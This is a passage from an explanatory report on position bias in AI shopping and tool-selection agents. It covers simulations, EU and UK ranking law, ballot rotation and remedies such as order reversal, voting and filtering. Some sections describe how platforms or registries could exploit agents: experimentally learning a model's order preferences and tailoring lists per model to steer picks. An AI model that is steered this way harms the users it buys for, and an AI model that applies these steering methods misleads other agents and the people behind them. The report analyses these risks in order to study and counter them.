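The two separate effects add up to a loss of 17.4%, less than half the loss when both adapt. Affonso attributes the difference to the platform's role as a gatekeeper. Sellers of better products make more profit per sale, so they can spend more on promotion. As long as the platform ranks by quality, promotion mostly helps the best products. When the ranking favours bids, weaker sellers can take the top places, and the worst seller's share of sales rises from 5.5% to 18.6%.

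In another test, Affonso fixed the weight of bids in the ranking and let only the sellers adapt. Buyers gained 7% to 9% at every weight up to two-thirds but lost 69% when the ranking depended on bids alone.

In the main simulation, the platform gained much less than buyers and sellers lost. It earned 0.027 per round, while buyers lost 0.112 and the sellers' combined profit fell by 0.070.

### Does the simulated agent resemble a real one?

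Affonso bases the position bonuses partly on ACES, citing a 77:23 split between the top and bottom halves of the page for Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini. But only Claude's coefficient gives that split, while Gemini's gives 59:41. In the supplement, Affonso attributes the figure to Claude alone.

At 0.90, though, the bonus for a high place is smaller than the top-row bonuses of Claude and GPT-4.1 in ACES. The bigger problem is that other factors have so little effect on the simulated agent's choices. The most expensive product costs 53% more than the cheapest, but this lowers its score by only 0.05. With the price sensitivity that Allouah and colleagues estimated for Claude Sonnet 4, the same difference would lower it by about 0.69.

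As a result, first place has a very large price equivalent in the simulation. Its advantage over a middle place is 1.30, so cancelling it would take a price increase of 1.30 / 0.30 = 4.33, almost nine times the price of the most expensive product. By comparison, the highest price equivalent for the top row in ACES was 113%.

The agent also barely distinguishes good products from bad ones. The best product scores higher for quality but loses points for its price, so its overall score is only 0.054 above the worst product's. Without biases, the agent would pick the best product 17.1% of the time and the worst 16.2%, so its choices would be almost random. The buyer's benefit would then be about 0.14, lower than the 0.191 buyers get when the platform and sellers both exploit the agent.

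The agent does well in the original market only because the ranking and the badge both point it to the best product. The simulation therefore shows what happens when a platform misleads an agent that depends almost entirely on these signals.

This also weakens Affonso's claim that fixing position bias would eliminate nearly 80% of the harm. That figure comes from a simulation with position bias alone, where the loss was 29.4%. When only position bias was removed, the loss was 13.6%, which is 63% lower than with all the biases present. But each loss is relative to a market with the same biases and no exploitation, and removing position bias lowers the benefit in that market from 0.303 to about 0.216. After exploitation, buyers would end up with about 0.186, no better off than if position bias had remained.

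Sellers also rarely pay for places in the simulation. The platform earns 0.15 for each level of the winning seller's bid, so an average income of 0.027 implies an average winning bid of 0.18. Since the lowest bid above zero is 1, at least 82% of sales went to sellers who had bid nothing. Bidding rarely makes sense for them, because a winning bid of 1 costs 0.30 and even the best seller makes only 0.34 on a sale. Much of the harm may therefore come from a ranking that no longer reflects quality, whether or not anyone has paid for the top place.

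The platform-only result is also odd, because sellers in that version never bid. The platform therefore earns nothing whatever it does and has no reason to prefer one ranking to another. Removing the best product's badge would by itself lower the buyer's benefit to about 0.22, close to the reported figure. The 27% loss may therefore reflect arbitrary choices rather than a profitable strategy, and the comparison between separate and joint effects depends on that loss.

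Affonso tested many variations, and buyers lost in nearly all of those that kept some position bias. The size of the loss varied widely:

| Change to the simulation | Buyers' loss |
|---|---|
| None | 37.1% |
| Position bonuses cut to a third | 24.8% |
| 36 sellers instead of six | 20.4% |
| Buyers overrule the agent half the time | 15.1% |
| Platform also takes a 10% fee on sales | 14.3% |
| All biases cut to a quarter | 10.6% |

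Affonso notes that real platforms typically take 10% to 30% of each sale, which is why the fee matters. Affonso attributes the smaller loss to sellers' thinner profits. Better products also cost more in this market, so a percentage fee gives the platform a reason to sell them.

In a conditional logit, shrinking the biases without changing the weight on quality makes the agent's choices more random, not more sensitive to quality. The last row is therefore not equivalent to raising the agent's weight on quality from 0.15 to 0.60, although Affonso treats it that way.

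If agents favour some positions in a list, whoever controls the order decides which products benefit. This gatekeeper argument doesn't depend on these numbers, and the 37% figure isn't a forecast of what buyers would lose in a real shop.

### Can a platform learn what an agent prefers?

Real agents are harder to exploit than a fixed formula. Different agents favour different positions, an update can change which positions an agent favours, and order loses its influence when one option is clearly better.

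Order can often sway an agent most easily when the options differ least. If two tools are equally good and cost the same, steering an agent from one to the other hurts the provider that isn't chosen, but not the user. Users lose more when products differ in many ways and the agent gives little weight to price.

A platform can overcome some of these difficulties by experimenting. Suppose a shop wants to know whether GPT-4.1 favours the top-left corner. If moving a product there raises its share from 12.5% to 37%, the shop would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about 45 visits for each position. Detecting a difference of one percentage point would take nearly 18,000 visits for each position, which a large marketplace could still manage. It could repeat the test after every model update.

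A company can also test the models directly. El Housni and Ibn Brahim (2026), in *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank real phone chargers, robot vacuums and pet leashes for shoppers who wanted a low price, good value or premium quality. They used most of the 32,400 rankings to estimate how strongly each model favored each product, then predicted its choices from new sets of ten. The product they expected to come first did so 78.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess.

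Their study doesn't report position effects, but a retailer could use the same method to measure them. The study also suggests that retailers could influence agents by leaving products out. In simulations with invented customer preferences, the most profitable catalogue was smaller on average when the retailer took the AI's shortlist into account. Retailers that ignored the AI in these simulations lost an average of 2.5% to 11.4% of revenue, depending on how many products they could offer and how many the AI showed.

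Experiments with the order of options are more useful when the experimenter knows which agent is choosing. Whoever operates a host program knows which model it runs, and a shop that gives agents a dedicated connection can ask them to identify themselves. An agent using an ordinary browser may be harder to recognise.

A registry that served DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 equally would gain almost nothing by always listing its favoured tool first, because the two models' opposite order preferences in Wang's exploratory study cancel out. If it detected which model was choosing and ordered the tools to match that model's preference, it could get its favoured tool picked about 80% of the time.

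These experiments show that a marketplace could order its list to exploit agents, but they don't show that any has done so. Affonso's data come entirely from the simulation. Outsiders would struggle to spot the practice because a shop's ranking already combines relevance, sales and payments. They would have to compare the results the shop gives different agents and people for the same search.

One dispute between a marketplace and an agent is about access rather than the order of options. Amazon argues that Comet, a tool from the AI company Perplexity that finds and buys products for its users, broke Amazon's terms of use. According to Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI*, Amazon obtained a preliminary injunction against Comet, but an appeals court paused it in March 2026, so Comet could keep working on Amazon while the case continued.

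### EU rules on ranking

The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 requires marketplaces and search engines to describe the main factors behind their rankings and explain whether businesses can pay for a higher place. The Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, from ranking their own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires traders that show consumers search results to disclose which results are advertisements or were ranked higher in return for payment.

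These laws define ranking as the prominence a company gives to options, whatever technology it uses to present them. Under that definition, a marketplace still has to follow the rules when software reads its list, though a court could take a narrower view. For example, the ban on undisclosed paid results refers to a consumer's search, and a company could argue that an agent's query on a consumer's behalf isn't the consumer's own. A tool registry may fall outside the Platform-to-Business Regulation if it serves developers and doesn't connect businesses with consumers.

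None of these rules requires evidence that a platform and its sellers colluded. Affonso argues that competition law would miss the harm in the simulation because that law targets coordination. But a seller that pays for a place has made an open deal with the platform, which the rules on paid ranking already cover. The harder problem is that disclosure, which lets a person discount an advertisement, may not help when an agent is choosing. The agent may never read the explanation of the ranking, or may read a "sponsored" label and favour the top place anyway.

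The law is less clear when the agent acts as the intermediary. As Göhsl explains in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Digital Markets Act covers an intermediary only if it has contracts with both the consumer and the business. A shopping agent can buy something from a retailer's website even if the agent's provider has no contract with the retailer. The gatekeeper rules might then not apply if the provider favoured certain retailers in its shortlist. AI services that answer questions without citing websites may also fall outside the definition of a search engine.

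These definitions may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the Platform-to-Business Regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus package, arguing that newer laws had made much of it redundant. The Digital Markets Act takes its definitions of marketplaces and search engines from that regulation. Göhsl argues that a repeal would therefore force lawmakers to amend the act and give them a chance to include AI agents. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that national governments had agreed their position on the package, which was still under negotiation.

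### New proposals and statements from regulators

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission published its proposal for the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which deals with AI agents directly. The Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Dolejš's Czech trade press article, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, describes the proposal's rules for software that makes contracts on a consumer's behalf.

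Consumers would have to choose whether to approve every contract, only certain kinds, or none. The proposal also includes a disclosure duty meant to stop agents from becoming "double agents" that appear to serve the user while working for someone else.

The duties on agents that Dolejš describes fall on the company that offers the agent. They could apply to a provider that takes money to favour a retailer, but not to a shop that arranges its own page to exploit another company's agent. Article 10 of the proposal, a broader ban, might cover that shop. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would prohibit any trader from running an online interface that is likely to manipulate consumers or materially distort their economic behaviour. Courts would have to decide whether misleading a consumer's agent counts as distorting the consumer's own behaviour.

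The proposal would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, but Parliament and the Council had yet to take positions on it in mid-November. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists the proposal's protection for people who use AI agents among the questions that still need careful study.

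The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has published guidance on how existing consumer law applies to AI agents. According to a law firm's summary, TLT's *Agentic AI CMA publishes guidance on consumer law and DMCCA risks*, businesses should be open about their use of AI if it might affect a consumer's decision. The authority can fine companies up to 10% of global turnover for breaking consumer law. The guidance isn't binding, but according to another law firm's summary, Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers*, the authority has made agents an enforcement priority and expects businesses to test what their agents produce. A business could find position effects before a regulator does by testing its shopping agent with the same products in different orders.

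On 31 March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator also opened a consultation on draft guidance about automated decisions. The guidance is not specific to agents, but Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* describes it as relevant to many systems that recommend or rank.

No US federal law explicitly addresses AI agents, according to Linklaters' *Digital commerce redefined*. It also notes that the EU's AI Act has no provisions for agents that buy things on their own, so in Europe the rules on ranking and consumer protection are more likely to apply.

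## What do rotation and random order achieve, in elections and for agents?

Rotation and random order spread the advantage of a good position, but voters and agents still respond to position. In an election, a single random draw gives the whole advantage to whichever candidate comes first, while rotation divides it among the candidates. For agents, either method can give equivalent providers equal shares of the picks over many requests, though any single pick may still depend on the order. Asking the agent again with the order reversed helps show which picks depend on order, but it requires a second model call.

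### One draw for everyone

The simplest rule is to draw the candidates' names by lot in each contest. Center for Civic Design's *Ballot Order* (2025), a guide for election officials, calls this inefficient and recommends drawing one random order of the alphabet for the whole state. California does this, and California Elections Code's *Section 13112* (2015) requires identical opaque capsules for the letters. According to the California Secretary of State, legislators introduced the system in 1975, after courts ruled that listing candidates alphabetically or putting incumbents first was unconstitutional.

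The drawn alphabet applies to every letter of a name, so Campbell comes before Carlson if M is drawn before R. This makes the draw slightly uneven, because candidates whose names start with the same letter split that letter's chance of coming first. If Campbell, Carlson and Young run for the same office, Young has a 50% chance of being listed first, while Campbell and Carlson have a 25% chance each.

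North Carolina instead draws a starting letter and whether the alphabet runs forwards or backwards. The guide's example uses five names: Cohen, Garcia, Li, Tawa and Williams. If the alphabet always ran forwards, Tawa would come first for eight of the 26 starting letters (M to T) and Williams for only three (U to W). The random reversal reduces this difference, but the chances of coming first still range from about 17% each for Garcia and Williams to 25% for Li.

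A fair draw still gives one candidate the advantage of being listed first, which decides about one in twenty of California's local contests. But it is better than a fixed alphabetical order, because the beneficiary changes from one election to the next. Meredith and Salant point out that alphabetical order helps the same candidates every time, and that those who win because of it also gain the advantages of incumbency.

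### Rotation by district or precinct

In statewide contests, California sets the order of names by random draw and then rotates it, moving the top name to the bottom in each new Assembly district. The names of state legislative candidates don't rotate, but each county draws its own order when a district crosses county lines.

Ohio rotates names by precinct, starting with alphabetical order in the first precinct. The *Office type ballots* section of the Ohio Revised Code also requires absentee ballots to show each name about equally often in each position. The number of ballot versions is the least common multiple of the numbers of candidates in the contests, so that every contest completes its rotation. A ballot with contests of two, three and four candidates therefore needs 12 versions.

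Rotation removes nearly all of the advantage that one candidate gets over another from ballot position. With seven candidates and California's 80 districts, three candidates come first in 12 districts each and four come first in 11 each. If first place adds two percentage points in each district and all districts cast the same number of votes, candidates listed first in 12 districts gain 0.3 points statewide and those listed first in 11 gain 0.275, a difference of 0.025 points. If a single draw set the order for the whole state, the difference between the first candidate and the others would be two points.

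But rotation gives candidates equal turns in each place without making the benefits equal. Incumbents seem to gain more than other candidates from being listed first, and they would keep that advantage under rotation.

Rotation can change the result of a close contest. A Center for Politics summary suggests that a fixed order would have decided the seven New York City primaries in which the advantage of being listed first exceeded the winning margin. Seven is probably an upper limit, since the candidate listed first might have won anyway or lost by more than the advantage. Meredith and Salant cite an Australian study in which the estimated advantage exceeded the winning margin in 40 of 595 contests, but the winner was listed first in only five of those 40.

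Rotation costs more than a single draw because officials have to prepare and check several versions of the ballot. Meredith and Salant cite an estimate that rotation cost Alaska $64,024 for its 1994 primary and general elections, or about $137 per precinct. At that rate, rotation across California's 24,000 precincts would cost about $3.3 million. Different versions can also confuse voters, for example if a sample ballot doesn't match the one at the polling place.

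Any draw also needs protection from cheating. In Russia's regional elections in March 2007, fair draws would have put the Unified Russia party first on the ballot in about two of 14 regions. It was first in eight. Meredith and Salant calculate that the probability of this happening by chance was less than 1 in 2,000.

### Why simple rotation is not fully neutral

With three options, simple rotation produces these orders:

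| Order | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Rotating three options gives the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Each option appears once in each position, but B comes directly after A in two of the three orders, and C never does. This matters if people compare each option with the one before it. *The Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order-Effects* called for more sophisticated rotation because candidates did worse directly after stronger ones.

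Suppose A, B and C are on a ballot, A is a strong candidate, and whoever is listed directly after A loses three points. With simple rotation, B loses an average of two points and C loses nothing. If officials used all six possible orders, B and C would each follow A in two of them and lose one point on average. But the evidence for this effect in elections is thin, because Meredith and Salant left the result out of the published version of their study.

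Simple rotation can also be unfair even when nobody compares neighbouring options. Suppose five tools are listed in the order A, B, C, D, E, but only A and B suit the request, and the agent takes the first suitable tool. A comes before B in four of the five rotations, so A gets 80% of the picks and B gets 20%. A fresh random order for each request would give each 50% in the long run.

A better set of orders can solve both problems without using every possible order. With four options, four orders are enough:

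| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

In what experimenters call a balanced Latin square, four options are shown in four orders. Each option appears once in every place, comes directly after each of the others exactly once, and comes somewhere ahead of each of the others in two of the orders. Three options need all six possible orders, and five options need ten of the 120 possible.

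Balancing neighbours on paper ballots doesn't always require more versions. The Ohio example with two, three and four candidates would still need 12, because 12 is also a multiple of six.

For tools, the choice between rotation and random order may matter less. Blankenstein and colleagues got very similar results from simple rotation and from random orders. But all their tools could do the task, so they didn't test lists where only two of the five were suitable.

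### Browser choice screens

Software can draw a new order for every person, which is impractical with printed ballots. In December 2009, Microsoft agreed with the European Commission to show Windows users in Europe a screen offering a choice of web browsers. IT World Canada reported that Microsoft had first planned to list the top five browsers alphabetically by maker. Rivals objected because this would have put Apple's Safari first, although few Windows users had it. The final agreement required a random order each time the screen appeared.

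In 2010, Microsoft announced in *The Browser Choice Screen for Europe* that the browsers appeared in random order, but the shuffle was faulty. Rob Weir, a software architect at IBM, counted how often each browser appeared in each place. According to Linux Today's *Doing the Microsoft Shuffle*, Microsoft's Internet Explorer came last 50% of the time, when a fair shuffle would have put it there 20% of the time. Google's Chrome appeared too often in the first three places.

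Microsoft's code had used a sorting routine and given it a random answer each time it checked which of two browsers should come first. Sorting routines aren't designed for random answers. Suppose a routine starts with A, B and C. It compares B with A and swaps them at random half the time. It then compares C with whichever is now second and again swaps them half the time. C therefore stays last half the time, whereas a fair shuffle would leave it last a third of the time. With this kind of routine, the last item stays last half the time however long the list is.

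Different browsers use different sorting routines, so the same code produced different patterns. A correct shuffle draws the first item from all five, the second from the remaining four, and so on. CodeGuru's *Microsoft changes European IE browser ballot shuffling algorithm* (2010) reported on 9 March that Microsoft had replaced the faulty code.

The fault was easy to detect because anyone could load the screen repeatedly and count how often each browser came last. In 100 loads, a fair shuffle would put each one last about 20 times, give or take four, so a count of 50 would be clear evidence of an unfair shuffle. The Center for Civic Design advises election officials to use bingo cages or lottery machines because observers can't watch a computer program choose. A tool registry that reorders its list for every request has to use a program, but it could publish the code and the starting number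 for each draw so outsiders could reproduce the order.

The EU's Digital Markets Act now requires gatekeepers to show people a choice screen for browsers, search engines or virtual assistants when they first use the gatekeeper's own. Apple's browser choice screen, introduced on iPhones in 2024, lists the browsers in random order.

### What rotation does for agents

A host program could rotate the order of its tools in the same way. If an agent picks the first of two identical tools 86% of the time, alternating the order gives each provider half the picks over many requests. On any one request, the agent still picks whichever tool is listed first 86% of the time.

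Rotation therefore helps providers more than users. Users lose nothing either way when the tools are equally good. But if one is slightly worse and the agent can't tell, it gets half of the requests under rotation, compared with 14% if the better tool were always listed first.

Rotation also doesn't remove a preference for one provider. An agent that picks tool A in 95% of runs when A is first and in 60% when A is second will still pick it 77.5% of the time in random order. That preference is reasonable if A is better, but unfair if it comes only from A's name.

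The average over both orders also may not be what an agent without position bias would choose. Buecheler and colleagues added the sentence "Only a few left in stock" to one of two matched products. GPT-4o accepted a price premium of 6.1% for that product when it was listed first and 0.9% when it was listed second. Combining choices from both orders gave a premium of 1.6%, well below the 3.5% midpoint of those two figures. The researchers also warn that a 50% share over both orders doesn't prove that an agent is indifferent, because an agent that always picks the first option would produce the same share.

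A host could randomize the order once per conversation instead of on every request. This would keep most of the computing savings from a stable order, though some of the savings between conversations would still be lost.

### Asking twice with the order reversed

A program can also ask the agent to choose twice, once in each order, before it runs any tool. Using the same 95% and 60% figures, and assuming that the two runs are independent, there are four possible results:

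| Pick when A is first | Pick when B is first | How often | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 57% | Preference for A |
| B | B | 2% | Preference for B |
| A | B | 38% | Preference for the first slot |
| B | A | 3% | Preference for the second slot |

The program can accept the pick when both runs agree, which happens 59% of the time, and toss a coin otherwise. A then gets the 57% of requests where both runs pick it, plus half of the 41% where they disagree, or 77.5% in total. A would get the same share from a single call in random order. The second call doesn't make the shares fairer, but it shows which requests the agent has no firm preference on. For those, the program could pick the cheaper tool or ask the user instead of tossing a coin.

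Neither agreement nor disagreement between the two runs is conclusive. If an agent picks the first of two identical tools 86% of the time, with some randomness in each run, two runs with the order swapped will agree by chance in about 24% of cases. Disagreement shows only that any preference was too weak to overcome the effect of position. In ABxLab, GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the first product, even when the second had a better rating, so its two runs would usually disagree even when the products differed in quality.

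Repeating a request with the options in the same order shows how much disagreement comes from chance. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated 493 requests to Jev, the model that gives probabilities instead of text, on comparisons from political science. Jev chose the same winner in 98.6% of cases. Reversing the order changed 8.8% of answers in one study and 8.5% in another, so chance explains only a small part of these changes.

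Choices can flip much more often when there is no right answer. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (Yazan, 2026), four models chose which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. Yazan asked about every pair in both orders and scored a pair as a tie if the two answers disagreed. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed their choice in nearly half of the decisive pairs when the options were swapped.

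Asking a model in both orders works even if nobody knows which position it favours. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) used models to judge pairs of solutions. They accepted a preference only when it was the same in both orders, and otherwise chose at random. On problems from one mathematics competition, GPT-5-mini preferred the first solution in 35% of comparisons between solutions by GPT-5.2, but in 68% of those between solutions by Qwen3-8B. A fixed correction for favouring the first option would have made the judgements of GPT-5.2's solutions worse.

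### Voting over several orders

With more than two options, a program can run the choice in several orders and pick the option chosen most often. For five tools, this takes five calls with simple rotation, ten with a set of orders in which each tool comes right after every other tool equally often, and 120 with every possible order. Trying every order of the eight products in the ACES shop would take 40,320 calls. The calls can run at the same time, so the user need not wait much longer, but each extra call costs money.

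*Hearing the Order* (2025), a study of models that process audio, notes that averaging answers over rotations or all possible orders consistently reduces position bias but takes more computation. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a form of majority voting that takes less computation and processes the different orders together in a batch.

Voting can be a waste when the tools really are equivalent. An agent that always picks the first of five tools will give each tool one vote over the five rotations. The program then needs a random draw to break the tie, and it could have made that draw at the start without the five calls.

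Voting also adds little when one answer is clearly right. *Maya a1* (2026) tested a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model on classification tasks, with the options in every rotation. The model's answer changed on about one of 106 items in a task with three options, two of 82 in a task with five, and none of 58 in another task with three.

Voting is most useful between these extremes, when the options differ in ways that matter but the model can't reliably tell which is better. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports that the order of candidate answers affects models' judgements most when the answers are close in quality.

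### What shuffling throws away

The main objection to shuffling is that a ranking often contains useful information. Suppose a search engine puts the best page in the top two of ten results 80% of the time, and an agent opens only the first two. Shuffling the results would lower the agent's chance of opening the best page from 80% to 20%. The agent may be less affected by the search engine's choices, but its answers will probably be worse.

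The objection is weaker when the agent reads everything. When Cuconasu and colleagues gave models the full text of five retrieved passages, the models were about as accurate with the passages in random order as in the retriever's order. The retriever was most useful for selecting the five passages.

A compromise is to shuffle only options that are nearly equal. If a registry scores five tools for relevance at 0.91, 0.90, 0.89, 0.60 and 0.58, it could shuffle the first three and keep the last two below them. An agent that stops early would still see a relevant tool, and none of the top three providers would always be first.

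In *Replacing Training with Memory*, Jeong, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this on database queries. For each question, one model wrote eight candidate queries. The researchers ran all eight and grouped those that returned the same result. They put the largest group first, because a result that many queries agree on is more likely to be right, and shuffled only within groups. Another model ranked the queries after each of several shuffles, and the researchers averaged the rankings.

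To test the method, they started from two different orders of the same eight queries and checked whether it selected the same query both times. Random selection would pick the same query twice in 12.6% of cases.

| Method | Same query both times | Same query and correct |
|---|---|---|
| One order | 19.0% | 11.5% |
| Several shuffles of the whole list | 23.0% | 14.2% |
| Several shuffles within groups | 29.0% | 19.2% |
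| Within groups, with separate scoring of close results | 33.2% | 22.6% |

Shuffling within groups gave more consistent results than shuffling everything. This may be partly because the largest group always comes first, so the two runs start from more similar lists. A model that favours the top group would also look consistent. A different query from the same group gives the user the same result, so the low percentages are less worrying than they seem.

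On one set of candidates, the full method raised accuracy only slightly, from 72.2% to 72.6%, while the average number of model calls per question rose from 0.7 to 3.0. Shuffling several times made the choice more stable, but without the separate scoring of close results, accuracy stayed at 72.2%.

Deciding which tools or products are nearly equal is harder than checking whether two database queries return the same result. Two weather services, for example, may differ in price, speed and coverage. If a registry shuffles tools with scores above 0.89, a tool at 0.88 will always be listed below them, so providers have a strong reason to push their scores just over the cutoff. The registry also chooses the cutoff, and could set it just below its own tool's score. Blankenstein and colleagues avoid the effect of order within the group by choosing a tool from it at random, but they still have to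 decide which tools belong in the group.

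## Can the agent or the listings be changed so that order matters less?

Some changes to how a model reads its options remove the effect of order completely, with little or no loss of accuracy in small models built only for choosing. But most of these changes require access to the model's internals. Developers who use a closed model can filter the options and pick randomly from those that remain, compare a shortlist in several orders, or give the model clearer listings. Telling an agent to ignore position has little effect.

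### Telling the agent to ignore position

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the agent's instructions. Allouah and colleagues told the shopping agents in ACES not to be influenced by a product's position. In another version, they added that the user was price-sensitive. The table shows the share of picks, calculated from their estimates, that the top row would get if all eight products were identical. An agent that ignored position would pick from the top row 50% of the time.

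| Model | Usual instructions | Told to ignore position | Also told the user is price-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78% | 74% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 73% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 60% | 45% |

On its own, the instruction lowered the top row's share by only two to six percentage points. With Claude in the text version of the shop, it instead raised the first product's estimated share from 30% to 35%, because the products in the middle of the list lost more of their advantage over the last product than the first one did.

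Mentioning price reduced position bias more, but it also changed what the agents bought. The weight GPT-4.1 gave to ratings fell by almost half, and Gemini's fell by three-quarters. That is fine for a user who wants the cheapest option, but it isn't a neutral way to remove position bias.

A model can read a price in the listing and give it more weight when asked, but position affects how the model processes the text, so the model may be unable to ignore it. Rewording the instructions in other ways doesn't seem to help much either. When Blankenstein and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, the model favoured different tools but was still biased.

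### Filtering the tools and drawing one at random

Blankenstein and colleagues had more success by taking the final choice away from the model. Their remedy works in three steps:

1. A small model, Qwen3-14B, reads the request and the list of tools, and returns only the tools that can do the job.
2. The program draws one of these at random, with equal chances.
3. The main model receives that tool in place of the whole list and carries on with the task.

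With GPT-4.1 mini as the main model, the position score fell from 0.422 to 0.079 and the provider score from 0.338 to 0.108. Chance alone would produce about 0.04. Some of the remaining bias may come from the filter, which still reads the tools in order and sometimes drops a suitable one.

The researchers tested the filter separately on 1,000 requests, each with eight tools, of which two to five were suitable. Of the tools it kept, 99.6% were suitable, so a random draw from them would rarely pick an unsuitable one. The filter kept 88.6% of the suitable tools and returned exactly the suitable set for 69% of requests.

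The filter did worst when only two tools were suitable. It kept both for 54% of those requests and just one for the other 46%. When it kept only one, it had in effect chosen the provider. If the filter tends to keep whichever suitable tool is listed first, the position effect has only moved from one model to another.

This method requires an extra call to a small model for each request. The main model also receives only the drawn tool, so if that tool fails, the program has to draw again. A tool that looks suitable may also be hard for the agent to use. One weather service still got few calls after the change, and Blankenstein and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 mini may have had trouble calling it even when it was the only tool available.

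A random draw is a poor choice when the suitable tools differ in quality. Suppose one weather service returns a correct forecast 99% of the time and another 90%. Choosing between them with equal odds gives the user a correct forecast 94.5% of the time, 4.5 percentage points less than if the agent always used the better one. The filter can't prevent this, because it only checks whether a tool can do the job.

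If nobody knows which service is better, choosing at random is no worse than an arbitrary pick. It also gives each provider a comparable mix of requests, so the operator can record failures and later favour the more reliable service.

The remedy works much less well for shopping, because products that meet a request usually differ in price. In ACES, Claude Sonnet 4 almost always picked the one listing in eight that was 1% cheaper, while a random draw would pick it in 12.5% of trials.

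### Making the listings clearer

Another option is to change what the agent reads about each tool. In Wang's tests with numerical limits, one tool's limit was too small for the request, and its listing also contained praise. Wang presented the same facts as ordinary prose, as labelled fields with the sales text beside them, and as labelled fields alone. GPT-5.4-nano picked the capable tool in 49% of trials with prose, 75% with fields and sales text, and 88% with fields alone.

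The order gap also shrank when the listings had only fields and no prose. Nano's preference for the second slot fell from 71 points to 20, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 14 points to zero.

But nano still responded to order. Its average of 88% and gap of 20 points mean that it picked the capable tool about 98% of the time when that tool was listed second and 78% when it was listed first. Nearly all its remaining mistakes therefore still depended on order, though it made fewer of them because the clearer listings made the right choice clear more often. Mini made no mistakes with fields alone, so order didn't affect its accuracy.

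Removing the praise seems to matter at least as much as using fields instead of prose. When neither listing contained praise, nano picked the capable tool in 84% of trials with prose and 88% with fields. For mini, fields made no clear difference until Wang removed the praise.

Fields also don't make every comparison easy. With fields alone, nano still picked the wrong tool in 30% of trials on the file task that mixed megabytes and gigabytes. Wang suggests that registries state limits in the units that requests normally use. Li, Qiao and Gao found that a field's name can also mislead an agent, as "recipient_id" did.

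A registry would have to impose this format on everyone, because a provider that dropped its sales text while its rivals kept theirs would lose traffic. Wang estimates that a full set of praise multiplies a tool's odds of being picked by about 23 with nano. The registry would also need to check the fields, since a provider could enter a false limit. Wang didn't test any form of checking.

Clearer listings can't help when the tools are the same, because splitting their descriptions into fields still gives the agent identical information about each one.

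### Making the model read every option the same way

A model processes the first option differently from the second because of its causal mask and position encoding. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, change both. Their method, PINE, needs no extra training, but the program has to mark where each option begins and ends. It then changes the model's attention as follows:

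- Each option can use information from all the others, including later ones. Within an option, each word still sees only the words before it.
- While the model processes an option, it treats that option as the last in the list.
- It arranges the other options by relevance, with the most relevant one nearest. It calculates relevance without the position encoding, so the original order plays no part.

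Suppose a translation tool is listed between two copies of a weather tool. With PINE, the representations of both copies can include information from the translation tool, so they end up the same.

The proof that order can't affect the output goes layer by layer. Each word's initial representation doesn't depend on where its option stands in the list. If a layer's input doesn't depend on the order, neither do the relevance scores, the arrangement based on them or the layer's output. That output is the next layer's input, so the same holds for every layer through the last.

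PINE often improved accuracy when models had to judge which of two answers was better. Llama-3-70B's accuracy in judging answers to reasoning problems rose from 78.9% to 87.6%. When the model had to answer questions from retrieved documents, accuracy rose by 1.2 points with 10 documents but fell by 2.0 points with 20, perhaps because the relevance scores become less reliable as the list grows.

PINE's main drawback is that it is slow. It took about twice as long as normal for two answers and eight times as long for 20 documents, although the researchers hadn't optimised their code. It also changes every layer of the network, so installing it requires access to the model's weights. A customer who uses a closed model through an API can't install it, though the company that runs the model could.

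Removing the effect of order doesn't make an agent treat providers equally. Suppose two weather tools differ only in their names. At a temperature of zero, an agent that ignores order will pick the same one every time, because even a slight preference for one name decides every request. That provider would get all the traffic. If an agent always picked the first tool instead, rotating the list would give each provider half. To share requests among equivalent tools, the program still needs to pick one at random.

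### Eight remedies on one small model

Researchers have recently tested similar methods on decision models like Jev, which output probabilities instead of text. Developers use these models for quick choices inside larger systems, including an agent's next tool call.

*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) compared eight remedies on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, using seven sets of tasks that included knowledge questions, sorting customer requests and choosing the next step on a website. The table shows some of the results. "Loss from order" is the average accuracy minus the share of questions the model got right in every order tested.

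| Remedy | Average accuracy | Loss from order (points) | Text processed per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 10.4 | 1× |
| Fixed correction for each place | 67.9% | 12.5 | 1× |
| Training twice on the data, reshuffled each time | 68.6% | 9.8 | 1× |
| Averaging over eight random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 | 8× |
| Shortlisting, then rotating the shortlist | 68.5% | 0 | 14× to 32× |
| Reading each option without the question | 60.5% | 0 | 1× |
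| Tree attention, added after training | 66.8% | 0 | 1× |
| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9% | 0 | 1× |

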